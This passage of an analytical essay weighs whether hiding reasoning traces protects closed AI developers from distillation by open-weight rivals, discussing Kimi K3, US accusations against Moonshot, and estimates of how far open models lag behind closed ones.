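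Three months later, open models had apparently caught up with GPT-5.5 in some subjects. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat GPT-5.5 on some tests, including programming, but remained behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By then, keeping GPT-5.5's traces secret protected OpenAI much less than it had in April, but OpenAI still gained something by hiding the traces of its better model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

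How much hiding the traces delays a rival depends on how fast the rival could use them. Suppose a company without a strong model of its own could read GPT-5.5's traces from the first day and needed two months to collect them, train on them and test the result. An open model of similar quality would arrive after four months, ready to use, so copying would put the company about two months ahead. That lead matters commercially because developers earn back their spending while their models are the best available, but it is much smaller than the advantage OpenAI had in 2024, when no open model came close to o1.

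Closed models' lead also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 open models trailed by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity and by about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Closed models' reasoning traces on such subjects would be more useful to a rival than traces of ordinary mathematics. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the overall lag at three months. Just Security cites an average lag of seven months since 2023, but for Chinese models behind American ones. An estimate of "about four months" is best treated as the middle of a range.

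Older closed models no longer have a lead to protect. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.6, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 146.9, and Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026 with 148.2. These differences are small, but a rival would now have little reason to prefer either OpenAI model's traces to those of a current open model. If competition were the only reason to hide traces, OpenAI could show developers the traces of both models, though it might reply that old traces reveal how it trains new models.

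Distillation may also be losing importance for the strongest models. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian summary of TechCrunch reporting, cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that distillation is no longer enough to build such models. He argues that developers also need advanced reinforcement learning and the enormous computing power it requires. If he is right, secrecy protects less than the four months suggest, because a rival with every trace of GPT-5.5 would still have to do most of the work.

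### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Closed developers can reasonably reply that Epoch measured their four-month lead while they were hiding their traces. If open models are good partly because they learned from closed models' text, as the February accusations allege, then publishing closed traces would help open models catch up faster, and the lead might shrink to one or two months. The free traces that seem to make secrecy pointless would also be partly a product of closed models. Secrecy would then matter most against the laboratories that build the best open models, because they have no better open model to learn from.

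The dispute over Kimi K3 is the best-known test of this reply. Soon after the release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, then published an analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its replies, The Insider reports. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, which also covers Kratsios's statement.

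Moonshot had already denied the rumours. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, attributed K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture, not to copying an existing model. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, but argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. A company that had never distilled American models would not need to be defended on the grounds that the practice is common.

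The specific charge about Fable is weak. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and he did not think anyone could generate enough data, train a model on it and release it within about two weeks. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticised the release of K3's weights but accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also complained about a lack of evidence. Neither Kratsios nor Bessent published any evidence, and Bessent did not explain what the watermarks were.

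The weaker accusation that earlier Claude models contributed something to K3 is more plausible. It fits Anthropic's account of 3.4 million exchanges, and Hancock's point about timing does not apply to it. K3's habit of calling itself Claude also fits, but is ambiguous evidence because a model can pick this up from internet text, as MiniMax M2 probably did when it called itself ChatGPT. Mahmood noted in testimony to Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1, but "external data" could mean many things.

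Closed developers may also have built on one another's models. According to Dir.bg, Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok and that the practice is widespread. TechRadar reported that OpenAI signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in July, and listed Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the other backers. The letter urges policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques for developing models with misappropriation.

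Hiding o1's traces did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing a comparable model, R1, within months. But if DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's answers and summaries, it might have released R1 even sooner with the traces.

In August 2026, researchers reported that outsiders could recover hidden traces from leading providers' models, according to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*. They implicated some open-weight models, including Kimi and GLM-5.2, though one researcher stressed that there was "no proof". If laboratories did train on such traces, that would strengthen both the reply that open models depend partly on closed ones and the case that secrecy was protecting less than its defenders assumed. Moonshot could settle much of the argument by publishing what it trained K3 on, but Dir.bg reports that the company did not answer questions about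 the training process.
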